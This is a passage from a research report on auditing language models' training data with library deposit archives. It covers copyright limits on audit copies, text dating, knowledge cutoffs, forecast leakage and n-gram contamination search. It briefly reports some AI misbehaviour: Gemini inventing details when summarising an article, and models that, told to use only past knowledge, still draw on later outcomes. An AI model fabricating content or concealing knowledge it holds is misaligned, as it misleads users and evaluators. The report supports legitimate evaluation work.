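The 2013 Regulations allow libraries to supply copies for parliamentary or judicial proceedings and for statutory inquiries, even from protected databases. The "reasonable proportion" limit does not apply to these copies, so a publisher suing a developer could obtain more of a deposited work than a researcher could. The copies must still be on paper unless the owner agrees otherwise.

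A regulator's position is less clear. Section 46 of the 1988 act defines a statutory inquiry to include an investigation under a power conferred by legislation. If the term has the same meaning in the 2013 Regulations, a regulator investigating an AI company could ask for copies too. The mining exception would be a weak basis for an enforcement case against one company, though, because such a case is hard to describe as research.

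| Auditor | Paper copies of UK electronic deposits | UK mining exception, where section 7 does not block it | EU mining exception |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University researcher | Yes, a reasonable proportion | Yes, if non-commercial | Article 3 |
| Journalist | Yes, for reporting current events | Doubtful | Article 4 |
| Party to a court case | Yes, including from databases | No | Article 4 |
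| Regulator | Yes, if the investigation is a statutory inquiry | Doubtful | Article 4, or Article 3 through a research partner |
| AI company | No, outside court proceedings | No | Article 4 |

EU law also lets member states allow copying for administrative and judicial proceedings, so a regulator or court there may not need a mining exception.

### The Like Company opinion

The first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice of the EU concerns an article about dolphins. In July 2023 balatonkornyeke.hu, a Hungarian site about Lake Balaton, reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. When a user later asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, to summarise the article, it described a 25-metre pool on the Tihany peninsula and critics who feared for the environment. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026),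 none of this was in the article.

The site's owner, Like Company, sued Google in Budapest, alleging that Google had trained Gemini's models on its articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. The Hungarian court referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two of them about training. In its comment on the case, the European Copyright Society urged caution because the facts were unclear and the referring court had conflated training with chatbot use.

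In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, delivered on 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar (2026) advised the Court not to answer the questions about training. He considered them hypothetical because nothing supported the assumption that Google had used Like Company's articles to train the models. He also reasoned that the press publishers' right covers only "online use" of a press publication, and that training is not such a use. However, he presumed that the chatbot had used the articles in its answers, since Gemini can fetch web pages while it responds.

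An archived copy of the dolphin article could prove what it contained on a given day, but not where the detail about the 25-metre pool came from.

Szpunar discussed training anyway, but warned that some of his views on it are provisional. According to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he thinks the mining exception generally permits training on protected works. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, describes two limits he places on this. Developers may not take text from obviously illegal sources such as shadow libraries, or bypass technical protection. They must also respect opt-outs, and Szpunar accepts robots.txt as a valid way to express one. Even a sentence in a site's terms of use could be enough if current crawlers can interpret it reliably. He points to the training summaries that the EU's AI Act requires as a way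 to check whether developers comply.

An advocate general's opinion does not bind the Court. The judges have begun deliberating but appear not to have ruled by early December 2026.

If the judges adopt this view of mining, proof that a developer trained on a newspaper will often not be enough to establish infringement. The newspaper would also have to show, for instance, that the text came from an illegal source or that the developer ignored an opt-out in force at the time. A web archive could help prove the opt-out, because crawlers normally fetch a site's robots.txt file before its pages, and an archive that keeps those files has a dated record of the site's instructions to crawlers.

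### Why testing a closed model is a legal trap

Suppose an auditor has read a deposited article in a reading room and wants to know whether a commercial model was trained on it. Most tests need the text itself. Some measure the probability the model assigns to each token. Others check whether the model can continue the article's opening word for word, or pick out a real passage from among paraphrases. If the model is closed, meaning its developer keeps the parameters private, the auditor has to send the passage to a company's server.

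That means sending a digital copy to a third party. For an electronic deposit, section 7 forbids this unless regulations allow it, and the 2013 Regulations do not. Even where section 29A applies, as with a scanned paperback, transferring the copy without the owner's permission infringes copyright. A promise by the company to delete the passage afterwards does not make the transfer lawful.

Querying a model with a text can also make that text less useful for later audits, because the company may keep the query and train a later model on it. This would especially damage the comparison set, the texts that the auditor knows were not in the training data and uses to calibrate the test. Business contracts often rule out training on customers' queries, but the auditor cannot easily check that the company complies, because its training data is secret.

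The simplest remedy is to use a different copy, because Section 7 restricts only the library's copy. An auditor who can still find the article online or buy the e-book needs only the date from the archive. Ordinary copyright still applies to any text the auditor sends. This remedy doesn't work for texts that survive only in the archive, which are the texts auditors most need it for.

An auditor can also leave the text out of the query, for example by giving only the newspaper, date and headline and asking what the article reported. The auditor then takes the answer into the library and compares it with the deposited text there. This is a much weaker test, because models can't reproduce most of what they were trained on, and they may invent details, as Gemini did with the dolphins.

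### Running the analysis inside the library

Some developers publish their models' parameters. A library can download one of these open-weight models and run it on a computer with no internet connection, so the deposited text never leaves the building. The auditor can also see the probability the model assigns to every token, which many closed services do not reveal.

The hardware is affordable for a national library. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes of memory, which two or three large graphics processors can provide. Calculating token probabilities takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. For 1,000 articles of 1,000 tokens each, the total is

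2 × (70 × 10⁹) × 10⁶ = 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations

A processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in under 25 minutes. The largest open-weight models have more than ten times as many parameters and need a much bigger machine. The main drawback is that the result applies only to the model in the library, so an auditor who finds signs that an open-weight model was trained on an exam paper learns almost nothing about ChatGPT.

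An audit for benchmark contamination may not need a model. The benchmark's questions are usually public, so the auditor can send them to the library, where staff can search the captures and send back the addresses and dates of any matches without releasing any deposited text. The search takes staff time, and under regulation 20 it still has to be the library's own research.

The auditor can't inspect such a search directly but can test it, for example by finding 50 questions by hand in the reading room and hiding them among the thousands on the list. If the staff's search finds 45 of the 50, it probably finds about 90% of questions of that kind.

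The library then has to decide what to release. Copyright does not protect facts about a text, such as its date and word counts. HathiTrust has released word counts for individual pages of millions of volumes, including many in copyright. Releasing fingerprints of the texts can be riskier than it seems.

A library could compute a fingerprint for every run of 13 words in a deposited article and give the list to a developer. The developer would do the same for its training corpus and look for matches, so neither would have to show the other any text. Nobody can calculate the words from a good fingerprint, but an attacker can guess them. Someone who knows the first 12 words of the article can try each word in a 50,000-word vocabulary as the thirteenth and see which resulting fingerprint is on the list, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. They can then use words 2 to 13 to find word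 14 in the same way, and continue until they have the whole article.

The library can prevent this by releasing a fingerprint for only every thirteenth run, so that the runs don't overlap. An attacker then has to guess 13 words at once, out of 50,000¹³, or about 10⁶¹, combinations. Stock phrases are far easier to guess, so a cautious library would leave them out. The developer still fingerprints every position in its own corpus, so a long exact copy will produce matches. But a 20-word exam question now has one fingerprint instead of eight, and a single changed word can prevent a match.

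It is an open question whether a list of fingerprints counts as a copy under section 7. A list that someone can use to rebuild the article is harder to defend than a count of matches. For most benchmark audits, the best choice seems to be for library staff to run the search and release only matches and dates. Testing whether a model was trained on a deposited text requires having the model in the library, which for now is possible only with open-weight models.

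### What libraries can offer now

The British Library is still recovering from the cyber-attack of October 2023. The attackers copied about 600 gigabytes of files and destroyed some of the library's servers. The attack also disrupted access to electronic deposits at other UK deposit libraries, which relied on shared systems.

The UK Web Archive's public search returned in October 2026 but still only goes up to December 2022. Most current models have later training cutoffs, so an auditor can't use the search to see what was online between that date and the cutoff. For that period, the auditor will have to ask the library's staff what they can search.

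CENL's 2026 survey of European national libraries may help identify those that could host an audit. CENL asked each library for one coordinated response by 15 August. The survey's definition of a text dataset includes ordinary downloads, features derived from texts, and controlled arrangements for computational access, which an audit inside a library would depend on. CENL plans a White Paper on how libraries create, publish, govern and reuse these datasets.

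The subject is fairly new for CENL, whose *AI Survey 2025* (2025) covered the libraries' own use of AI and how advanced it was. Lu and colleagues, who edited the early results of the 2026 survey, include staff of the British, German and French national libraries, so three of the institutions an auditor might approach are already involved.

The National Library of Norway has trained language models on its own collection. In 2021 it released NB-BERT, trained on the library's digitised and digital texts. A later study of copyrighted material in Norwegian models found that adding books and newspapers tended to improve performance, although fiction seemed to reduce it.

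For newer models, the National Library of Norway has been negotiating with rights holders. Brygfjeld (2025), who works at the library, describes a government mandate for parallel talks on newspapers and literature. The parties were first to agree on principles, including the type and age of the content, who may use it and for what purpose, and how to license the resulting models. Formal negotiations over agreements, licences and payment followed in early 2025, and Parliament was to deal with the budget that year.

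These models could be very useful for developing audits, because the library knows which texts they were trained on and holds similar texts that were left out. Researchers could check whether a test flags a deposited book for a model trained with it but not for a model trained without it. Pythia and OLMo allow similar experiments, but mostly on English text that anyone could download.

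## Establishing when a text was first public

An auditor usually needs to know the first day anyone could read a text. Archives rarely record that day, but they may hold up to four other dates, from which the auditor has to work out a range.

### The dates an archive may hold

The stated publication date appears on the title page, at the top of a web article or in the library's catalogue. It is often right, but it depends on a publisher or cataloguer having recorded it correctly, and for a book it may give only the year.

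The date of deposit is the day the library received its copy. UK publishers must send the British Library each printed book within a month of publication, so a printed book's deposit and publication dates should be close. A receipt proves that the text existed in that form by that date, but not that it was public, since a publisher can deposit an e-book before it goes on sale.

The capture time comes from the crawler's own clock, so a site owner can't easily alter it. If the crawler had no password, the capture proves that the page was public at that moment. The page can't have first appeared later than that, but it may have been online for years before the crawler found it. A Danish capture of a subscription newspaper proves only that subscribers could read the page.

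The fourth date is the "Last-Modified" time that a website's server can include in its reply, which the archive's WARC file keeps with the page. For a PDF that someone uploaded once and never changed, this may well be the upload time, months before the capture. Many servers build each page on request, and then the field is missing or gives the time of the request. Moving a site to a new server can also reset the date, and the site's operator can set it to anything. It is a useful hint for PDFs but proves little on its own.

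### What two captures can show

Suppose a model's training cutoff is 31 January 2025. An archive captured an exam board's page on 10 January, when a certain question was not on it, and again on 3 March, when the question had been added.

The question was not on this page in the first capture, on 10 January, but it was public by the second, on 3 March. The board added it in the 52 days between the captures, unless it had posted the question earlier and taken it down. The cutoff falls 21 days into that period, so the captures don't show whether the question was online before the cutoff.

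It is tempting to divide 21 by 52 and report a 40% chance. But that treats every day as equally likely, when exam boards tend to publish on fixed dates, and it covers only one page. If T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ are the dates on which the question first appeared on each page that ever carried it, then it first became public on the web at

T = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ)

T can't be later than any of these dates, so a latest possible date for one page is also a latest possible date for the question. An earliest possible date for one page doesn't limit T in the same way, because another site may have posted the question years before. If 40% is a fair estimate for the exam board's page, the chance for the web as a whole is at least 40%.

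The auditor can therefore conclude that the question was public by 3 March, but not whether it was public at the cutoff. The question belongs neither among the texts that the model could have seen nor in a comparison set of texts that it could not have seen. If the cutoff had been 30 April, the captures would have shown that the question was public before it. With a cutoff in December 2024, they would have made the question only a plausible non-member.

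More captures may help. Common Crawl or the Internet Archive may have visited the page on 20 January, and a single capture from that day containing the question would show that it was public by then. To establish the earliest date the text could have been public, the auditor needs something that the text depends on. A question that quotes a news report of 5 February can't have been on any website before that date.

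### How dates go wrong

The most common problem is a page that changes but keeps its old date. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports many such pages in tests of date-limited web searches. One was a database of missile launches, first published in 2017, that listed launches up to 2023. Another page gave its last update as 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Databases of figures have the same problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Enron, which in 2002 drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many data collections no longer report the original figures.

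An archive protects against this kind of error because each capture keeps the page as it was. But each capture time applies to a single file, and a page may consist of dozens of files captured at different times. If a file has no capture from the same time as the page, the archive's viewer usually substitutes the nearest one it has, so a page from 2019 can appear with a worksheet from 2021 inside it. The auditor should look up the capture time of the file that contains the question.

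Reprints can make a text look newer than it is. A 2019 exam question may come from a 1994 textbook, and a catalogue may date a 1920 novel by its 2015 e-book edition. A deposit archive has an advantage over an ordinary web archive here because it may also hold the textbook, if only on paper. Catalogue records for journals and other serials are especially risky because they often give the year the series began.

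### Stated and effective cutoffs

The other date in the comparison, the model's training cutoff, is no more certain. In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues introduced the idea of an effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that a model fits best. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on the opening 512 tokens. Perplexity is a measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

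perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Perplexity is 1 if the model is certain of every token in advance, and 2 if it gives each token a probability of one half. The month with the lowest average perplexity is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

The estimated knowledge cutoff for the Pythia models was March 2020, the date of the copy of Wikipedia in their training data. For RedPajama, an open imitation of Meta's LLaMA, it was 2019, although the training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. Cheng and colleagues searched the data and found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents were versions from before 2023. They identified two causes: new Common Crawl releases contain a lot of old text, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies with small differences, such as different citation numbers.

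An effective cutoff of 2019 does not rule out that RedPajama was trained on later text. The effective cutoff is the date that best matches a model's knowledge of a source. To identify texts that were certainly not in the training data, an auditor needs the date of the last text included.

Newer studies mostly use questions about dated events, which also work on models whose probabilities aren't available. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models with 1,713 questions from news reports and used an algorithm to find sudden drops in answer quality. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used 9,000 multiple-choice questions on financial facts, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. It fitted a curve with a high level, a decline and a low level, and took the first month at the low level as the boundary of the model's knowledge.

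| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Measured date | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 for reliable knowledge, July 2025 for all training data | February 2025 | Li and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 (January 2025 for some subjects) | March 2026 | Li and colleagues |
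| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |

For Claude Haiku 4.5, the measured boundary matches Anthropic's date for reliable knowledge, February 2025, but Anthropic says the training data runs five months further. An auditor who took February as the cutoff could count texts from that spring as certain non-members when some of them were in the corpus.

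The two OpenAI models in the *FinCutBench* rows seem to contain information from after their stated cutoffs. For Sol the excess may be small, because repeating the analysis on resampled questions gave dates from March to June. Astra's date was much more stable, with 97% of the repeats giving June. On the fitted curve, June is the first month at the low level, so Astra still does somewhat better on facts from May, which is after its stated cutoff. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of those facts may have become public earlier than the question writers thought.

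Claude Sonnet 4 has two measured cutoff dates because its answers got worse in two steps, which Pęzik and colleagues think may reflect separate phases of training. They also warn that a model may refuse questions about events after its declared cutoff even if it was trained on later text. Asking a model for its cutoff is even less reliable. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, almost three years before the date OpenAI states.

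The measured date of a model's knowledge cutoff also depends on how obscure the questions are. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform. GPT-6 and two Claude models could name the successor of each of the 29 provinces that the reform absorbed. Even with the reform mentioned in the question, they named the correct new ward, a much smaller unit, only 40 to 65% of the time. These ward scores are minimums because the models sometimes returned empty answers. A test built on wards alone could easily have placed the models' cutoffs too early.

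Paleka and colleagues point out that the safest limit is the model's release date, because a fixed model can't have been trained on anything later. A developer can still add newer facts to the hidden instructions that a chatbot receives with each conversation. Anthropic's instructions for Claude reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's training cutoff was November 2024. Online services may also replace a model without changing its name, so the auditor should record the date of each test.

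Using the release date leaves few texts that are certainly new. Those texts also differ from older ones in topic and wording, so a date split alone is a poor way to test whether a text was in the training data.

### Keeping later knowledge out of a test

Dates are most useful for keeping later knowledge out of a test, most clearly in forecasting. Researchers usually test how well a model predicts events by using questions whose outcomes are already known and trying to hide those outcomes from the model. Forecasts are often scored with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

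Many forecasting systems search the web, and researchers try to limit the search to pages from before the forecasting question opened. El Lahib and colleagues tested the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on 393 settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A language model graded every page for later information, and its grades exactly matched those of human graders on 76% of a sample.

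About a third of the pages contained material from after the date limit. At least one page gave a strong clue to the outcome for 71% of the questions on Google and 81% on DuckDuckGo. At least one page gave the answer outright for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

The leaks made a model look better at forecasting than it was. On 93 questions from 2025, each with at least one page that gave away the answer, the model scored 0.24 (lower is better) when it read only clean pages, about the same as without search. It scored 0.11 when it read the pages that contained strong clues or the answer.

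Some of these leaks came from edited pages and wrong dates. Others came from the material around an article. The text of one 2016 article didn't contain the answer to the question, but a box of related articles beside it did, a North Korean missile launch in December 2023. The absence of an event from a page can also reveal an outcome. A CNN timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, so the model could infer that there had been none by 2024.

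El Lahib and colleagues recommend using stored, dated copies of web pages instead, though they did not test any. A deposit archive holds such copies, and they would remove most of these leaks if the auditor also checked the embedded parts. The ranking of search results could still leak later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the city's Institute of Virology featured prominently in the results, probably because the search engine had learned from the pandemic what people look for. An archive's search program should therefore use simple word matching or a ranking model from the period.

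The choice of questions can also reveal their answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher tests a model on that question in 2025. The researcher can only score the model on a question that has been settled, and the Queen would not have turned 100 until 2026, so the answer must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published forecasting set had answers that could be inferred this way, and at least 10% in another.

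Even with a clean search, the model may have learned the outcome in training. Some researchers tell it to use only what people knew before a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this instruction on nine models with 477 questions. The models did much better on questions settled before their training cutoffs than on later ones, and the instruction removed only 48% of the difference.

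One comparison makes it unlikely that the later questions were just harder. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1, which has an earlier cutoff, scored 0.204 (lower is better). On questions that were new to both, GPT-5.1 did slightly better. The models' written reasoning would not have exposed the problem, because almost none of it mentioned later events.

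*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) found that better prompts help, but models still often fail to withhold information when instructed to.

This matters more for some tasks than for others. In the *FinCutBench* study, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly recalled companies' earnings per share 87% of the time for results published before its knowledge began to decline, and 31% of the time for results published after that point. When it forecast the same earnings from older accounts, its accuracy did not clearly drop more than that of an older comparison model, so a model may have memorized an outcome without using it in every forecast.

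### Models trained only on old text

Training a model from scratch only on text from before a set year is a more thorough way to keep later knowledge out. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes a small model trained on books published between 1880 and 1914, and calls this the only method "guaranteed to be free of anachronism". Experience with larger models built since then suggests that the guarantee depends on how accurately the books are dated.

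Talkie is a language model with 13 billion parameters and a training cutoff at the end of 1930. According to *Introducing talkie* (2026), by Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, an earlier, smaller version named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version produces facts about the United Nations and the division of Germany. The developers had filtered the training text for telltale modern phrases, but the filter missed some documents. They suggest that later facts may have entered through books with wrong catalogue dates, or through introductions and footnotes added to old books. They also found that the newest text-recognition software sometimes inserts modern facts when it transcribes an old page. A library that rescans its books with such software could therefore add anachronisms to a text that had none.

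In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) traced particular leaks in another model, TypewriterLM, to probable sources. They trained the model on 54 billion tokens of text, nearly all from Harvard's library with a small share from books digitised by the British Library, then asked it about events up to 2025. Output from one version included the fact that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and output from an earlier version described the US Civil Rights Act of 1964.

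The researchers searched the corpus and found both facts in serials, the first in a series on American mineral resources that began in 1882 and the second in the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. The filter had dated each volume by the year its series began, so it let in volumes published long after 1913. A deposit library normally receives a serial issue by issue, so its receipt dates, where it has kept them, could correct this error.

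Under the stricter scoring rule, the leakiest version of TypewriterLM answered only one of 1,168 questions about later events correctly (0.1%). But it also answered only 6.2% of the questions about events before 1913 correctly, and its corpus presumably covered most of those events. If it recalled leaked events at the same rate, one correct answer would mean that the corpus covered between 1% and 2% of the later events. The true share could well be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in fewer documents and is harder to recall.

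Classical Chinese texts are harder still to date, because the open collections give no publication dates. In *Lüshi-1840* (2026), Liu set out to train a model on books written before 1840. Liu initially dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines, which put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. The resulting corpus contained very little from after 1644 except scattered modern material. When Liu gave the model a list of emperors' reigns ending with the one current in 1840, it continued with the next reign, which began after the cutoff.

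Liu then had a language model classify most of the books by title, category and opening lines, and deleted paragraphs that named later reigns or modern scholars. A search for those names then found almost nothing, but that only confirmed that the deletion had worked. So Liu searched for signs of later text that the cleaning rules had not used, and found at least four whole books that appeared to date from after 1840 and a medical classic that still had 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor.

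Tests of the finished model revealed none of this. Liu compared how well it and a modern model predicted historical annals compiled after the cutoff. The predictions of Liu's model became worse for events after about 1820, because the court chronicles that dominate the later part of the corpus end there. The four late books made up only 0.05% of the text, too little to show up in such a test. Liu could find them only by searching the corpus, which an auditor of a closed commercial model can't do.

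## Searching an archive for benchmark questions

Outsiders can't search a closed model's training corpus, but a library can search its own archive for a benchmark's questions. Each match has a capture date that the auditor can compare with the model's training cutoff. The usual method is to look for runs of words that appear in both the question and an archived page. This works well for exact copies but often misses reworded ones.

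### From a question to a score

The program first cleans the text so that trivial differences don't prevent a match. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open training dataset, gives a typical sequence. The dataset's developers convert variant forms of a character to a single form, lowercase the text, split it into tokens and drop common words such as "the". They also filter out exam instructions and other stock phrases. An auditor has to clean the archive's text and the questions in the same way.

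The program then cuts each question into n-grams, overlapping runs of n words. A question of L words has L − n + 1 of them, and 13 is a common choice for n. It looks up each n-gram in the archive and computes the share found:

η = (number of the question's n-grams found in the archive) / (number of n-grams in the question)

If η reaches a chosen threshold, the program flags the question and someone reads the matching pages.

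The formula counts an n-gram as found wherever it occurs, so a question can score high even if its fragments are scattered across several pages and no single page contains all of it. An auditor who wants a date should therefore recalculate η for each matching capture.

The tool described in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives rare n-grams more weight, so a common phrase like "which of the following statements is" adds little to the score. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on another family of open models, uses a modified version with n-grams of eight tokens for questions instead of the default five. Short questions have to match more closely than long ones.

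These choices make results hard to compare. *Excess Separability* (2026) gives the example of two well-known studies, one of GPT-3's training data and one of the web corpus C4, that used different n-gram lengths and cleaning methods.

### What a few changed words do

A 60-word question has 48 overlapping 13-grams (60 − 13 + 1). If one word in the middle of the archived copy is different, the 13 that contain that word fail to match, and the other 35 (73%) still match.

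| Words changed in the archived copy | 13-grams found | Share | Threshold of 20% | Threshold of 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48 | 100% | Flagged | Flagged |
| One, in the middle | 35 | 73% | Flagged | Missed |
| Two, far apart | 22 | 46% | Flagged | Missed |
| Three, far apart | 9 | 19% | Missed | Missed |
| Every thirteenth word (four words) | 0 | 0% | Missed | Missed |

The rows for two and three words assume that no n-gram contains more than one changed word and that no change is near either end. In the last row, every run of 13 words contains a changed word, so nothing matches, although 56 of the 60 words are the same.

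Small edits affect short questions more. A 20-word question has only eight 13-grams, and changing any of its six middle words leaves none of them intact. Shorter n-grams reduce this problem, but they also turn up more often in unrelated text. With 8-grams, the 60-word question still scores 85% after one change (45 of 53).

### Choosing a threshold

To reach 80%, the 60-word question needs 39 matching n-grams, which takes an unbroken run of 51 words if they all come from one passage. To reach 20%, it needs only ten, so a shared run of 22 words is enough. A run that short could be a sentence of background that the examiner took from a textbook.

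The better threshold depends on which mistake would do more harm. An auditor who wants to say that a question was online should use the high threshold, because a false match would undermine the claim. The low threshold is better for choosing texts that a model has not seen. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026) needed such texts to test membership inference on OLMo 2, whose training data is public. They rejected any candidate with 20% or more of its 13-grams in that data, and criticised an earlier test set for allowing up to 80%. The texts they kept still had an average overlap of about 5%.

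*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses both thresholds, classing a question as clean below 20%, dirty at 80% or above, and suspicious in between. For some benchmarks, the result depends on which threshold is used. In a search of a large web corpus for 1,000 items from HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, 341 were suspicious and none were dirty. HellaSwag is therefore 34% contaminated in that corpus by the lower threshold and 0% by the higher one. For ARC-Challenge, the choice hardly matters, because 341 questions were dirty and only four were suspicious. An audit should therefore publish both counts.

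### How an index finds a phrase

Reading through trillions of words for every n-gram would take far too long, so search tools build an index first. One kind, the suffix array, lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. For "to be or not to be", the list is:

| Position | Text from that position |
| --- | --- |
| 6 | be |
| 2 | be or not to be |
| 4 | not to be |
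| 3 | or not to be |
| 5 | to be |
| 1 | to be or not to be |

Every occurrence of a phrase is now in one block. The last two rows begin with "to be", so the phrase occurs twice, at positions 5 and 1. To find the block, the program checks whether the phrase comes before or after the middle of the list, then repeats this with the remaining half. For 1.4 trillion tokens, that takes about 41 steps.

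*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) built such an index for a corpus of that size in about 48 hours on one machine with 128 processors. The index needs seven bytes per token, two for the token itself and five for its place in the list, or roughly 10 terabytes in total. Counting a phrase's occurrences takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long the phrase is.

The FM-index, which Xu and colleagues use, is much smaller. For each row of the sorted list, it stores the character that comes just before that position in the text. Identical characters tend to end up next to each other in this order (in English, most rows that begin with "he " store a "t"), so they compress well. The program can rebuild the original text from the index, so it needs no separate copy. It searches backwards from the last character of the phrase, and each earlier character narrows the block of matching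 rows.

An FM-index is about 0.44 times the size of the text. Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, measured Infini-gram's suffix array at 9.9 terabytes for 6.7 terabytes of text, or about 1.5 times the size of the text, which makes an FM-index roughly three times smaller. Xu and colleagues say that a suffix array is six times the size of the text, which would make an FM-index about fourteen times smaller, but their figure seems to assume that the array lists every byte rather than every token.

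The smaller index is slower to search. Counting the occurrences of a 50-character string took between 0.4 and 1.7 seconds, depending on the corpus, and retrieving 3,000 characters of a matching page took up to 4.5 seconds.

### What Infini-gram mini found

Xu and colleagues indexed 83 terabytes of text from three sources. The Pile, an open training corpus with text up to 2020, supplied 1.3 terabytes, and DCLM-baseline, a filtered selection of web pages up to 2022, supplied 16.7 terabytes. The remaining 65 terabytes came from seven monthly releases of Common Crawl, January to July 2025. The index took up 36.9 terabytes. Building it took 99 days of computing on a machine with 128 processors and two tebibytes of memory. They had split the text into 137 parts, so 137 such machines could have done the work in 19 hours.

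They then checked 24 benchmarks, sampling 1,000 items from each of the larger ones. They searched for 50-character strings instead of 13-grams, with each string starting one word after the previous one. They searched only for the questions, because an answer may be a single letter or number. For reading tests, they searched for the passage.

Twelve of the 24 benchmarks had more than trivial contamination. The table gives the percentage of dirty items for seven of the 24, using figures from the project's website, *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*. The last four columns are Common Crawl releases from 2025.

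| Benchmark | Pile | DCLM-baseline | January | April | May | June |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 13.2 | 28.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.8 | 34.1 | 11.9 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.0 | 0.7 | 74.2 | 7.3 |
| AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 13.3 |
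| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The paper's main table gives 5.0% for GSM8K in DCLM-baseline, but its detailed counts support the website's 0.4%.

SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so its 40% hit rate shows that the corpus contains Wikipedia text, not that the questions leaked.

GSM8K's contamination rate rose from 0.7% in April to 74.2% in May, then fell to 7.3% in June. Xu and colleagues trace most of its dirty items to a dataset on Hugging Face that reuses the questions. A single page or file can contain much of a benchmark, so the rate for any one month may depend on whether the crawler fetched it. An auditor should therefore search every crawl up to the cutoff. A national archive that rarely visits Hugging Face could miss such a leak.

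### Reading the hits

Xu and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o-mini to sort the dirty items by what the matching page contained. The resulting percentages don't quite add up to 100.

| What the page contained | Pile | DCLM-baseline | Common Crawl, January 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The question and the exact answer | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58% |
| The question, with the answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
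| The question without the correct answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| Unrelated text | 3.1% | 1% | 3% |

A question without its answer is a weaker kind of leak, because the model still has to work out the answer. The page may even give a wrong answer. Most of the GSM8K hits come from a dataset that includes deliberate errors in the solutions to test whether models notice them.

The unrelated matches came from very short questions. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?" is a benchmark question that also occurs in an unrelated dialogue on the web.

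The sorting probably undercounts answers, because GPT-4o-mini was given only 400 characters on either side of one match. Exam boards often publish answers in a separate file. In the invented chemistry case, this method would record the June exam paper as a question without an answer, although the mark scheme was published in August. An auditor should search for the mark scheme separately and give dates for both the paper and the mark scheme.

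A hit may also be the source of the benchmark rather than a copy of it. AIME 2024 problems come from a competition whose papers are on a public website, and that website was one of the hits. Other hits were copies, such as a blog post that quoted a GPQA question as an example. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports 13-gram overlaps between an educational web corpus and three benchmarks, including MMLU, but these were shared background passages, not leaked answers.

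An auditor can often use capture dates to tell whether a page is a source of the benchmark's questions or a copy of them. A page captured before the benchmark existed can't be a copy. A page captured later could be either, so the auditor has to look at the rest of the page. Finding twenty of the benchmark's questions in the benchmark's order suggests a copy, while finding one among thirty other questions on an exam board's website suggests the source.

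### What the search misses

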